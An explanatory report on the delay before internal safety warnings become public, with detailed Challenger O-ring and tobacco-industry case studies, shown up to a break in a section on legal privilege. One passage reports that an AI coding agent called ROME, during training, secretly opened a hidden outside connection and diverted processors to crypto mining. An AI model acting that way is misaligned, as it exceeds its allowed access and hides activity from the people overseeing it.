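# How long internal safety warnings take to become public, and why

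## What counts as an internal warning, and when it becomes public

People who work for an organisation often learn that its product or activity is dangerous before anyone outside does. They may write about the danger, argue about it and report it to their managers for months or decades before the public hears of it. This report examines how long that takes and what causes the delay.

Most of the evidence comes from five cases with unusually full written records. Engineers wrote about faulty rubber seals (O-rings) in the space shuttle's booster rockets for more than eight years before Challenger broke up in January 1986. Scientists at American cigarette companies told their employers that smoking causes cancer, but the companies disputed it in public for decades, until lawsuits in the 1990s brought out their files. Merck's staff discussed signs that the painkiller Vioxx might harm the heart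 years before the company withdrew it in 2004. Boeing employees raised questions about flight-control software on the 737 MAX before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Facebook's researchers found evidence that its products harmed some users, which became public in 2021 when a former employee gave the research to a newspaper and to regulators. Staff at companies that build AI systems can now also see dangers before the public does.

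These cases differ so much that nobody can compare their delays without first fixing what starts the delay and what ends it.

### Internal warnings

An internal warning is a dated record in which someone inside an organisation says that its product or activity may cause serious harm. Boisjoly's *Memo from R. M. Boisjoly to R. K. Lund* (1985) is a clear example. Roger Boisjoly worked on the O-rings at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the shuttle's boosters. On 31 July 1985, he wrote to the company's vice president of engineering that a disastrous seal failure was possible.

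"Inside" has to include contractors, or Boisjoly's memo would not count as a warning within the shuttle programme. Whistleblower law defines insiders similarly. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects current employees, former workers, shareholders and the staff of contractors and suppliers when they report breaches of EU law.

A rumour is not a warning in this sense, because it has no date to count from. This definition is narrower than that of the directive, which also protects spoken reports, so an organisation whose staff avoid writing things down will look as though nobody in it ever objected. Later testimony can fill some of the gap, but it is weaker evidence because a witness who describes a meeting after a disaster already knows the outcome.

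A routine bug report records a fault without claiming that serious harm could follow. Whether a document counts as a warning depends on its content, not its form. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) lists among Thiokol's papers a routine weekly activity report in which the engineer Robert Ebeling wrote "Help!" and "This is a red flag" about the lack of support for the team working on the seals.

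Research findings are harder to classify, because a result can be evidence of a danger that only some of its readers see. In 1977 Thiokol filled a booster case with water under pressure and found that the joint between segments bent open, where the designers had expected it to close. According to the Presidential Commission, Thiokol's engineers did not believe that this would cause significant problems, and they scheduled no further tests. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, saw the same data and wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Ray's report counts as a warning, but the test result alone does not.

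The first warning can be hard to date even when the documents are available. Ray's colleague Glenn Eudy wrote on 2 September 1977 that some people thought the joint had a design deficiency that needed correcting, but he named no consequence. Another Marshall memo first spelled out the consequences, hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure", on 9 January 1978. A strict definition of a warning would start the count in January 1978, and a looser one in September 1977. The four-month difference matters little in a delay of eight years but would matter a great deal in one of six months.

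An accident does not count as an internal warning or as the publication of one. Almost none of the millions of people who learned on 28 January 1986 that Challenger had been destroyed knew that engineers had written about the seals. Boisjoly recalls, in an account at the Online Ethics Center, that his boss had stamped the July memo "COMPANY PRIVATE" and that very few people saw it until he read it to the Presidential Commission on 25 February 1986, four weeks after the accident.

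### Public to whom

Whether a warning counts as public depends on the audience. At least five audiences matter: managers, the regulator, the people who bear the risk (patients, pilots, a shuttle crew), specialists who read the technical literature, and the general public. One of them can know about a danger long before another learns of it.

A warning can reach some managers without reaching those who make the decision. Several managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew about the O-rings, but the Presidential Commission established that the officials who approved the launch did not know the seals' recent history, or that Thiokol had first advised in writing against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. The relevant date is therefore when a warning reaches someone with the power to stop, change or withdraw the thing in question, rather than just a sympathetic supervisor.

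The word "public" on its own refers to the general public. A warning is public once a person with no special training, access or reason to search could learn its substance, for example from the ordinary press, an open hearing or a recall notice.

Telling a regulator about a hazard does not make the warning public, and the law sometimes forbids the regulator to pass it on. American manufacturers must report potentially hazardous products to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). According to the CPSC's *CPSA Section 6(b) Fact Sheet*, the agency may not release what a firm reports unless it has sued the manufacturer, accepted a voluntary plan of corrective action, obtained the firm's permission, or published a finding that public health and safety requires disclosure. Before releasing other information that identifies a manufacturer, the agency must send it to the firm for comment and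 wait at least 15 days. If the agency then decides to publish over the firm's objections, it must give five more days' notice, during which the firm can go to court.

Supporters of the rule think that secrecy brings in more reports. *Consumer Product Safety Act, Section 6(b)* (2020), a paper from the law firm Mintz, argues that companies report more readily when they need not fear that inaccurate or misleading disclosure will damage their reputations. Remington Gregg, in *Delay and Secrecy*, written for the campaign group Public Citizen, objects that the procedure is laborious and keeps critical safety information from consumers. Both could be right, because confidentiality may lead companies to report a danger sooner but also lengthen the wait between the report and public disclosure. The public gains only if the time saved exceeds the time lost.

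### The sequence of dates

Five dates, with four delays between them, describe a case in full: the first evidence of the danger (E), the first written warning (W), the day the warning reaches people who can act (A), the day somebody tells a regulator or the affected party (N), and the day the public finds out (P).

- Recognition delay, from E to W, is the time in which evidence exists and nobody has yet written that it means danger.
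- Escalation delay, from W to A, is the time the warning takes to climb the organisation.
- Notification delay, from A to N, is the time in which people who could act know, and neither the regulator nor the affected party does.
- Publication delay, from N to P, is the time after that until the public knows.

The disclosure lag is the sum of the last three:

disclosure lag = escalation delay + notification delay + publication delay = (A − W) + (N − A) + (P − N) = P − W

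Disclosure lag excludes recognition delay because no one can disclose a warning before someone has made it. Recognition delay still needs a separate figure, since an organisation can keep its disclosure lag short by never examining its data closely.

The middle dates cancel, so a mistake about A or N doesn't change the total, but it does shift the blame. If investigators wrongly conclude that a chief executive saw a memo in March when it arrived in September, they will mistake six months of slow escalation for six months of concealment. A is usually the hardest date to find, because a memo shows when it was sent but seldom when anyone read it. Some modern rules happen to help. The European Union directive requires an organisation's internal reporting channel to acknowledge a report within seven days, which creates a dated receipt, although the person who signs it may have no power over the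 product.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. A company sells an electric heater.

| Date | Event | Delay that ends here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2021 | A plug melts in a bench test and the technician logs a failed sample | none (first evidence) |
| 10 May 2021 | An engineer writes to a supervisor that the plug could set fire to homes | recognition, 70 days |
| 7 September 2021 | The memo reaches the head of product safety, who can stop sales | escalation, 120 days |
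| 16 March 2022 | The company reports the fault to the regulator | notification, 190 days |
| 4 July 2022 | The regulator announces a recall | publication, 110 days |

The disclosure lag is 120 + 190 + 110 = 420 days, but the people involved could each truthfully give a different number. The company can say it told the regulator 190 days after its senior staff learned of the fault, while the engineer would count 310 days to the same event. A customer whose house burned down in June 2022 would count from the melted plug. The breakdown also shows where a remedy could help. A perfect internal hotline, for example, would have saved at most 120 of the 420 days.

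Real cases do not always follow this order. When an employee goes straight to a newspaper, the regulator finds out at the same time as the public, so N and P fall on the same day and the publication delay is zero.

### Three hard examples

An internal warning may turn out to be wrong. In 1984 the lawyer Dan Bolton used internal documents from Dow Corning, a maker of silicone breast implants, to win a case in San Francisco for Maria Stern, whose autoimmune disease the jury blamed on her implants. According to Frontline's *Chronology of Silicone Breast Implants*, the court then sealed the evidence. In December 1991 Bolton gave the US Food and Drug Administration several internal documents it had never seen. Many of the company's memos became public two months later.

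Later research did not support the jury's verdict. In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine concluded that implants can harden or scar the surrounding tissue but do not cause major diseases such as lupus. California Healthline's *Breast Implants* quotes the committee as writing that it "can find no evidence that these women are ill because of their implants". Zuckerman (1999), in *When The Subject is Breast Implants, How Much Information is Enough?*, objected that the conclusion on autoimmune disease rested on only 17 epidemiological studies, almost all of them funded by interested parties. That objection was fair in 1999, but it lost some of its force when researchers at a government institute examined one of the largest sets of patient data and also found no convincing link to connective tissue disorders (National Cancer Institute, *NCI Study Finds No Conclusive Evidence*, 2004).

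On this evidence, an internal memo about hardened tissue would have been right and one about lupus wrong, but both would count as internal warnings, and the disclosure lag is measured the same way for both. People deciding in 1984 could not consult a report from 1999, and counting only the warnings that came true would make insiders look far better at foresight than they are, which is hindsight bias. The European Union directive likewise requires that a person who reports had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true at the time. False alarms also belong in the count because they are one of the drawbacks of early disclosure. Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in 1995 with some 20,000 lawsuits against it.

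Many warnings that might be called wrong are only unconfirmed. On the morning of the Challenger launch, managers from Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that they could not assure a safe flight with so much ice on the launch pad. Ice did not cause the accident, which left the warning unconfirmed but not refuted. The Presidential Commission still called the decision to launch in those conditions questionable.

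Some dangers are public, but hardly anyone reads about them. *Let It Flow* (2025), a long technical report by an Alibaba-affiliated team with Weixun Wang as lead author, describes the training of ROME, an AI agent that writes and runs code. Deep in a section on training data, the team reports that a company firewall flagged a burst of security violations from its servers. The researchers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. When they matched the alert times against the training logs, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. Without being asked, the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency.

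The paper appeared in December 2025. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) reports that it drew wide attention only in March 2026, after Alexander Long, the head of another AI company, pointed to the passage on social media. Axios published *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) on 7 March, at least nine weeks after the paper came out.

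It is better to end the lag in March, when the general public could learn of the incident without looking for it, and to give the December date beside it as publication to specialists. One could argue for December, since the team hid nothing and is not responsible for what journalists choose to read. But if availability alone were enough, an organisation could meet any duty of disclosure with a paragraph in an appendix. The full lag cannot be calculated from either date, because the team dates the first alert only to "early one morning".

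The third difficulty arises with the tobacco companies. Medical researchers published strong evidence in 1950 that smoking causes lung cancer, but the companies kept their private agreement secret for decades. The secrecy mattered even though the hazard was public, because a smoker who heard scientists say one thing and manufacturers another could reasonably think the question was open, and would think otherwise on learning that the manufacturers' own scientists had conceded the point. In such cases, the lag therefore runs until the company's own view becomes public, and the date the hazard itself became known is listed separately beside it.

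### How a warning comes out

Warnings reach the public by six main routes.

- The organisation can make a voluntary statement, as the team behind ROME did.
- The law can require a report, which usually goes to a regulator and may stop there.
- In legal discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, opposing lawyers can obtain internal papers, although a judge may keep these from the public with a protective order.
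- An insider can become a whistleblower and report the danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation, or to the public through the press.
- An outside investigator, such as a journalist, an academic or an independent tester, can find the danger or the documents without the organisation's help.
- After a disaster, an accident inquiry can call witnesses and demand files, which is how Boisjoly's memo came to be read aloud in 1986.

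One warning may get out by several routes. Dow Corning's papers came out of a storage room through discovery and were then sealed, and a lawyer gave them to the regulator seven years later. The lag ends on the first day that the substance of the warning reaches the general public by any route.

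## Warnings that come to seem normal: the Challenger O-rings

On 9 February 1986, twelve days after Challenger broke up and its crew of seven died, the public learned that people inside NASA had warned about the O-rings. The Marshall memo that first spelled out the consequences of a seal failure dated from January 1978, eight years earlier. During that time, managers at NASA and Thiokol ordered tests and held reviews, and each time concluded that the shuttle could keep flying. Deliberate concealment, which kept the tobacco companies' files closed for decades, explains little of the delay.

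### The joint and its seals

Each booster was a stack of steel cases packed with solid fuel. Crews assembled the last joints between cases at the launch site, so engineers called them field joints. The rim of one case (the tang) fitted into a slot in the rim of the next (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the booster to seal the remaining gap. Putty inside the joint shielded the rubber from the heat. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the putty outward, compress the air in front of it and force the primary O-ring into the gap. The secondary O-ring was a backup.

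The joint opened under pressure, as the 1977 test had shown, so the gap widened just as the rubber had to fill it. Engineers called this joint rotation. An O-ring could seal only if it sprang back fast enough to follow the moving metal. Thiokol told Marshall in August 1985 that the secondary ring would seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, was less likely to seal between 170 and 330 milliseconds, and had only a slight chance after that.

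Gas damaged the rings in two ways. Sometimes a jet of gas passed through a hole in the putty and burned a pit in a ring that had already sealed, which engineers called impingement erosion. In blow-by, gas got past a ring before it sealed, left soot behind the ring and eroded the rubber much faster.

### The warnings from 1978 to 1986

John Miller, who headed Marshall's solid rocket motor branch, signed the January 1978 memo, but the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident established that Leon Ray had written it. It went to Glenn Eudy, and investigators found no reply. Ray and Miller wrote again on 19 January 1979, calling Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable". This time a copy went to George Hardy, who ran the booster project. Thiokol apparently received neither memo. Ray also took the data to two O-ring manufacturers that winter, and officials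 at one of them thought the joint needed a different type of seal, but NASA kept the design.

The shuttle first flew in April 1981. After pressure tests in May 1982, Marshall's managers accepted Ray's argument, which he had made since 1977, that joint rotation could disable the backup ring. On 17 December 1982 they moved the joint from "Criticality 1R" (the R stood for redundancy) to "Criticality 1", the class for parts with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA's rules required a backup, so the shuttle now needed a waiver to fly. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. He later testified that people in the programme had considered the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had".

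Two blunter warnings followed in July 1985. Richard Cook, a budget analyst who had just joined NASA, was assigned to find out what a repair might cost. On 23 July he wrote that the seals were compromising flight safety and that a failure during launch would be catastrophic. Cook was not an engineer and was reporting what engineers at headquarters had told him. Eight days later, Roger Boisjoly gave a technical reason for alarm in a memo to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. On an April flight, the primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed. If that happened in a field joint, Boisjoly wrote, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held.

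The last warning came on the evening of 27 January 1986. Forecasters expected about 26 degrees Fahrenheit at launch time the next morning. Thiokol's engineers argued in a teleconference with Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center that cold rubber would spring back too slowly. In their 1985 bench tests, a compressed O-ring had kept contact with the metal at 100 degrees and lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75. At 50 degrees it had not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes. Lund recommended against launching below 53 degrees, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight.

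Hardy, by then deputy director of science and engineering at Marshall, said he was appalled at the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's staff then left the line for about 30 minutes. According to testimony to the Commission, Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation.

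### How the warnings became public

At the Commission's first public hearing, on 6 February, a Marshall official acknowledged some erosion of the primary seals but testified that NASA had never seen any on a secondary seal. That was wrong; inspectors had found an eroded secondary seal in June 1985. On 9 February the New York Times published extracts from internal NASA papers, including Cook's memo. Harwood's *Voyage Into History* (1986) attributes the leak to disgruntled employees.

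NASA first responded by questioning Cook's competence. The next day, the Los Angeles Times article *'85 Study Saw No Peril in Rocket Seal Erosion* (1986) quoted Cook's supervisor, Michael Mann, who said that Cook had no technical training and that the engineers had voiced no "catastrophic concern". On 10 February, Weeks told a closed session of the Commission that it should largely discount the memo. At the same session, NASA handed over its documents on the seals, which the Commission had requested after reading the newspaper. Cook testified in public on 11 February. Just before he did, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, reported that a piece of the seal he had squeezed in ice water did not spring back.

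The argument on the eve of the launch became public separately. Berkes (2006), in *Challenger*, recalls that he and a colleague at National Public Radio each persuaded a Thiokol engineer to talk on 19 February. Both engineers feared for their jobs and insisted on anonymity. By 21 February the story had reached New Zealand, where The Press ran *Rocket-builders had doubts about flight* (1986).

| Date of warning | Warning | Public by | Disclosure lag |
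|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January 1978 | Marshall memo on hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure | 9 February 1986 | 8 years 1 month |
| 17 December 1982 | Marshall classes the joint as having no backup | 9 February 1986 | about 3 years 2 months |
| 23 July 1985 | Cook's memo | 9 February 1986 | 201 days |
| 31 July 1985 | Boisjoly's memo | 9 February 1986 | 193 days |
| 27 January 1986 | Thiokol's engineers oppose the launch | 21 February 1986 at the latest | 25 days at most |

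The disclosure lag was therefore just over eight years for the earliest warning that named the consequence, and about six months for Boisjoly's, which was the clearest. Boisjoly's text became public only on 25 February, but newspapers had already reported its substance. The recognition delay was short, at about four months from the pressure test of September 1977 to the first memo.

The lag is harder to divide into its parts, because the escalation delay could end at any of three dates. The head of the booster project was sent a copy of a memo containing the warning after a year, a headquarters official signed a waiver that described the danger after five years, and headquarters received a detailed briefing after seven and a half, on 19 August 1985. No outside regulator had to approve a launch, so the affected party was the crew, and the astronauts were not told until the day the warning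 became public. John Young, who headed the astronaut office, wrote after the accident of "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". The notification delay was therefore between six months and seven years, depending on which date is taken as the end of escalation.

### How damage came to seem acceptable

The joint's designers expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings. By that standard the design failed on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, when gas burned a pit 0.053 inches deep in a primary ring. The headquarters review before the next flight did not mention the damage. The shuttle flew seven more times, over more than two years, before a field joint showed damage again.

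In February 1984 a flight came back with two damaged rings. Thiokol calculated that a gas jet could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. The design had allowed no erosion, but some was now permitted, with a margin of 0.005 inches. The entry in Marshall's problem log was "Remedial action-none required".

Two flights in 1985 should have cast doubt on this reasoning. In January, at 53 degrees, soot got past the primary rings in two field joints, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Thiokol judged that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". In April a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches of its primary ring, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and gas eroded the secondary ring as well. Lawrence Mulloy, by then the manager of the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint,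 which formally barred flights until someone fixed the problem or explained why it would not recur. He then waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's last.

The justification for these waivers was that a low-pressure leak test had missed a badly seated ring, and the remedy was to raise the test pressure. But the test blew holes in the putty, through which gas could reach the rings. As crews raised the pressure from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damaged nozzle rings rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 percent. Engineers at both organisations knew the test could cause erosion but accepted this because they wanted proof that the rings were seated.

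The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) calls this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996. A group gradually comes to accept results that its own rules first treated as faults. She describes the sequence in Retro Report's *Lessons From the Challenger Tragedy*. Engineers tested the first damaged ring, thought they understood it and saw the next launch go well. When the damage returned, they widened the range they would accept. They treated a safe landing as evidence for the next decision, although it showed only that the damage had not yet been fatal.

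Vaughan points out in *System Effects*, a later chapter on the shuttle accidents, that many parts showed anomalies on every mission, so the O-ring erosion did not stand out as a signal of danger. Hindsight bias makes the pattern look much clearer to someone who reads only the O-ring papers after the accident than it did to the engineers.

The British sociologist Barry Turner had described something similar in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). Turner concluded from official inquiries into British accidents that a disaster usually follows an incubation period, often years long, in which people overlook or misread a growing number of events that contradict their beliefs about the hazard. Challenger's incubation period would run from the 1977 pressure test to the launch. The staff overlooked very little in that time and measured the erosion to a thousandth of an inch, but they misread what it meant.

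### Why senior officials did not know

Normalization explains why the people closest to the joint kept approving flights, but not why their superiors had so little chance to disagree. Vaughan attributes that to structural secrecy, meaning that an organisation's layers and paperwork weaken a warning even when nobody is trying to hide it.

NASA reviewed each launch at several levels, from the contractors up through Marshall and the programme office in Houston to headquarters. In February 1985, after the coldest flight so far, Mulloy brought one of the lower reviews an 18-page analysis that marked temperature as a concern. By the headquarters review on 21 February, a single chart with no mention of temperature had replaced the analysis.

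Marshall did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so no anomaly reports on it went to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme in Houston. Aldrich testified that he also missed the discussions of summer 1985, because Marshall dealt directly with headquarters. An order for new booster cases might have alerted him, but it came out of a budget he did not control. According to Cook's testimony, a list of budget threats that included the seals reached NASA's Administrator, James Beggs, that August. Beggs told the Commission's investigators that he had no specific concerns about the joint at the time.

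In December 1985 Marshall's engineering director wanted old problems closed, and Thiokol asked to close the O-ring file while its engineers were still working on a repair. When the Commission's chairman asked Brian Russell of Thiokol why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system then recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy called this an error, but because of it the launch constraint did not come up in the final reviews.

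Some of the silence had more personal causes. People are often reluctant to pass on bad news, even to strangers, as the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser showed in 1970. Inside an organisation, they also have to worry about how a superior will react. Robert Ebeling, the Thiokol manager who had written "Help!" in October 1985, came to believe that the company should ship no more motors until it fixed the seals. When asked whether he had said so, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

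The Commission thought Marshall's management tended to contain serious problems rather than report them. On the evening before the launch, Marshall's deputy shuttle manager advised his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich. Reinartz testified that he himself decided not to. At about 11:30 that night, Reinartz and Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by telephone. Mulloy reported that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas, but he did not mention the argument about the O-rings that had ended minutes earlier. His reason was that the matter belonged to his own level of management and was settled. Structural secrecy is a weak explanation of this conversation, because he and Reinartz were speaking directly to the official who needed the information.

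### Whether managers knowingly overrode the engineers

Many people think managers understood the danger and flew anyway because they were behind schedule. The Commission partly supported this reading. It concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission's view: managers "had known (or should have known)" of the hazard. The words in brackets allow that some managers did not recognise the danger, and so did not knowingly override it.

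There is good evidence of pressure to launch. Mulloy did not deny asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch, but he said his point was about inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight. Boisjoly and Lund testified that the burden of proof had switched. Thiokol normally had to show its motor was ready, but that night it felt it had to prove the motor would fail. A source told Berkes that NASA had "coerced" the company. Aldrich and a colleague told investigators that NASA approved the 1983 waiver so that the next shuttle could fly, which Weeks denied. Russell still says the lesson is that managers failed to heed their own experts, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he toured NASA to make the point in person before the Artemis II moon mission.

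Feynman compared the repeated launches to Russian roulette. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan rejecting the comparison. She argues that the damage analysis and the successful flights had convinced both engineers and managers that it was safe to fly. The testimony supports her on several points. Boisjoly said he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions because the secondary ring would seal in the first moments. In June 1984 Marshall pressed for design changes, but Thiokol's engineers would not agree that any were mandatory. Hardy also refused to launch if Thiokol objected, which a manager determined to fly at any risk would probably not have done.

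Vaughan's account is strongest for the years up to 1984. By the summer of 1985, several people had plainly classed the joint as dangerous. Mulloy had put a launch constraint on it, and later admitted that nobody understood the April damage when they found it. Lund wrote that August that a leak at any joint would be catastrophic. The shuttle kept flying while they worked on a repair, and the Commission found that the August briefing alone should have led headquarters to require a fix before the next flight. On the night before the launch, pressure from the customer probably changed the decision, although Mason testified that it made little difference to him. But the first warning was already eight years old, so an override that evening cannot explain why it had taken so long to become public.

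### The dispute over the charts

Another explanation is that the engineers' presentation was partly to blame. The managers on the call compared only the flights that had suffered damage, whose temperatures ranged from 53 to 75 degrees with no obvious pattern. One participant objected that a flight at 75 degrees had also had blow-by. Boisjoly replied that the soot on the cold flight had been far worse, but when asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not.

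A link to temperature appeared when the Commission later added the flights without damage. Only three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above had O-ring damage, while all four at 63 degrees or below did. The statistician Edward Tufte argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers reached the right conclusion but supported it with the wrong charts, none of which plotted damage against temperature for every flight. Tufte drew that chart, which shows that the temperature forecast for 28 January was far below that of any earlier launch.

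Wade Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues objected in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002) that Tufte's chart used temperatures the engineers did not have and mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures. They also objected that it measured damage in general, when the engineers' argument that night was about blow-by. The Commission's flight-by-flight table gives them some support, because it draws on a Thiokol report revised on 10 February 1986, after the accident. The contrast between warm and cold flights also depends on which joints one counts. The Commission's figures cover field joints, the kind that failed. Adding the nozzle joints from the same table raises the number of warm flights with damage from three to ten out of 20, which makes the contrast much weaker.

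A better chart might still have changed the outcome, because Hardy had already said he would not overrule Thiokol, and Thiokol's managers were looking for a reason to hold their position or drop it. But that change would have come only hours before the launch, and nobody had asked for such a chart in the year since the first cold-weather damage. The Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had ever compared the full flight history with temperature.

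### Duties that depend on someone's judgement

NASA's internal rules required managers to report launch constraints to the programme office in Houston, and critical problems to both Houston and headquarters. Marshall reported neither the constraint nor the argument on the night before the launch. Mulloy thought the argument did not need reporting because Thiokol and Marshall had resolved it. A law requiring organisations to tell a regulator about known dangers would have the same weakness, because it would do little to reveal damage that the responsible staff had already classed as acceptable.

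A rule could instead require a report whenever a result departs from the original design prediction, whatever anyone thinks of the risk. The O-rings would have triggered it in November 1981, more than four years before the accident. But the shuttle came back from every mission with anomalies, so the rule would have produced many reports, and a regulator might have paid no more attention to the O-ring damage than NASA did. Limiting the rule to parts with no backup would cut the number of reports. The field joint entered that class in December 1982 and next showed damage in February 1984, so even the narrower rule would have produced a report almost two years before Challenger's last flight.

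## Warnings hidden because silence pays: the tobacco companies

American cigarette companies publicly disputed the link between smoking and lung cancer for more than 40 years after one of their scientists had accepted it in writing. Mistaken belief explains much less of this delay than it did at NASA, where managers had come to believe that O-ring damage was tolerable. The cigarette companies' lawyers warned that a jury would punish the companies if it saw their files, and the companies spent heavily to keep those files from juries.

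### A public danger and a private opinion

The danger of smoking was public by the early 1950s. In 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham wrote in the Journal of the American Medical Association that excessive and prolonged smoking "seems to be an important factor" in lung cancer (quoted in *Tobacco and the invention of quitting*). In 1952 Reader's Digest, then the most widely circulated magazine in the United States, published an article on the danger, "Cancer by the Carton". Cigarette sales fell sharply the next year, according to *Remembering to Forget* (Coraiola and Derry, 2020).

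Outsiders could not know that people inside the companies agreed. In 1953 Claude Teague, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the published research and wrote that clinical data "tend to confirm the relationship" between heavy smoking and lung cancer. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) reprints the passage from the company's files. Teague had run no experiments, and anyone with a medical library could have read the same studies, but his survey still counts as an internal warning. The recognition delay, counted from the 1950 article, was about three years.

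That December, the presidents of the largest companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 the companies ran a full-page advertisement, the Frank Statement, in 448 newspapers. In it, they said they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and promised to pay for research overseen by independent scientists.

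Whether this was a lie when it appeared is debatable. No evidence shows that the president of R.J. Reynolds had read Teague's survey, and the companies later argued in court that their pledges were not false when they made them. Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who heard the case, accepted in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006) that scientists reached no consensus until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. But she found that in the 1950s the companies began a joint campaign to deny a link that they had acknowledged in internal documents.

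Later documents make the companies' silence harder to excuse. In the spring of 1958, three British scientists, at least one of them from British American Tobacco, toured the American industry. They reported that everyone they met, with one exception, believed smoking caused lung cancer, in the sense that smoking was an indispensable link in the chain of events leading to the disease. Ciresi and colleagues conclude that most American companies "secretly believed" it by then. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the visitors recorded the opinions of individuals, though these included company officials and scientists. In 1961, the consultants Arthur D. Little told Liggett & Myers that cigarette tobacco contained "cancer causing" and "cancer promoting" materials.

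The companies were ahead of public science on nicotine. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore "in the business of selling nicotine". The Surgeon General's report six months later called smoking a habit, and his office did not declare nicotine addictive until 1988. As late as 1994, Philip Morris told a government advisory committee that addictiveness was largely a matter of opinion, as *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* recounts.

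The secrecy affected what happened in court. In 1960 a jury rejected a claim against R.J. Reynolds over a smoker named Lartigue, apparently because it was not convinced that smoking had caused his cancer. The appeals court said that a manufacturer does not insure its customers "against the unknowable". Teague's survey was in the company's files. Ciresi, a plaintiff's lawyer, and colleagues think such papers would surely have changed the verdict. That seems too strong, because the jury could have heard about the same studies from any expert witness. But jurors would probably have found it harder to doubt the link if they had known that the company's own scientist accepted it.

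### How the papers came out

A few documents became public in 1988, when lawyers for the family of Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker, showed a jury the Arthur D. Little memo. Many more followed in 1994. Merrell Williams, a paralegal who had sorted files for Brown & Williamson's lawyers, had secretly copied thousands of pages. On 7 May, the New York Times described company papers, including Yeaman's memo. Days later, a box of them reached Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco.

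Minnesota sued the industry that August. Ciresi and colleagues represented the state and a health insurer, and built their case around papers that the companies had kept out of four decades of lawsuits. They obtained about 35 million pages, but the companies withheld tens of thousands of documents until April 1998, when the trial was well under way and the US Supreme Court refused to halt their release. McCallum (1998), in *STATE'S CASE...more secret docs presented in court*, reported that the companies had handed over about 39,000 documents, and that several indicated that lawyers had directed the industry's research on smoking and health.

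The companies settled on 8 May 1998 for about $6.6 billion. Later that year they signed a $206 billion agreement with 46 other states. Both settlements required them to make their internal files public, and *Open doorway to truth* puts the resulting release at about 70 million pages.

| Date | Internal record | Public by | Disclosure lag | Danger public from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Teague's survey at R.J. Reynolds | 1998 at the latest | 45 years at most | 1952 |
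| Spring 1958 | British scientists' report on opinion in the American industry | 1998 at the latest | 40 years at most | 1952 |
| 1961 | Consultants' memo to Liggett & Myers | 1988 | 27 years | 1952 |
| July 1963 | Yeaman's memo on nicotine | May 1994 | almost 31 years | 1988 |

Almost all of this time was notification delay, with little escalation delay. The companies' presidents were discussing the cancer evidence within a year of Teague's survey, and Yeaman was a senior officer. The Food and Drug Administration did not regulate tobacco, so the people to notify were the smokers, and telling them would have meant telling the public.

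Kessler's 2006 ruling formally confirmed what the papers had already revealed. She wrote that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for more than 50 years, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She also ordered them to publish corrections. They appealed for years, and according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, the corrections appeared only in 2017 and 2018.

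### Privilege, protective orders and sealed settlements

In 1970 David Hardy, whose law firm had long defended the industry, wrote to Brown & Williamson about its files. He warned that any document or testimony that seemed to admit that cigarettes cause disease "would likely be fatal to the defense". By then lawyers had taken over much of the industry's strategy from Hill & Knowlton.

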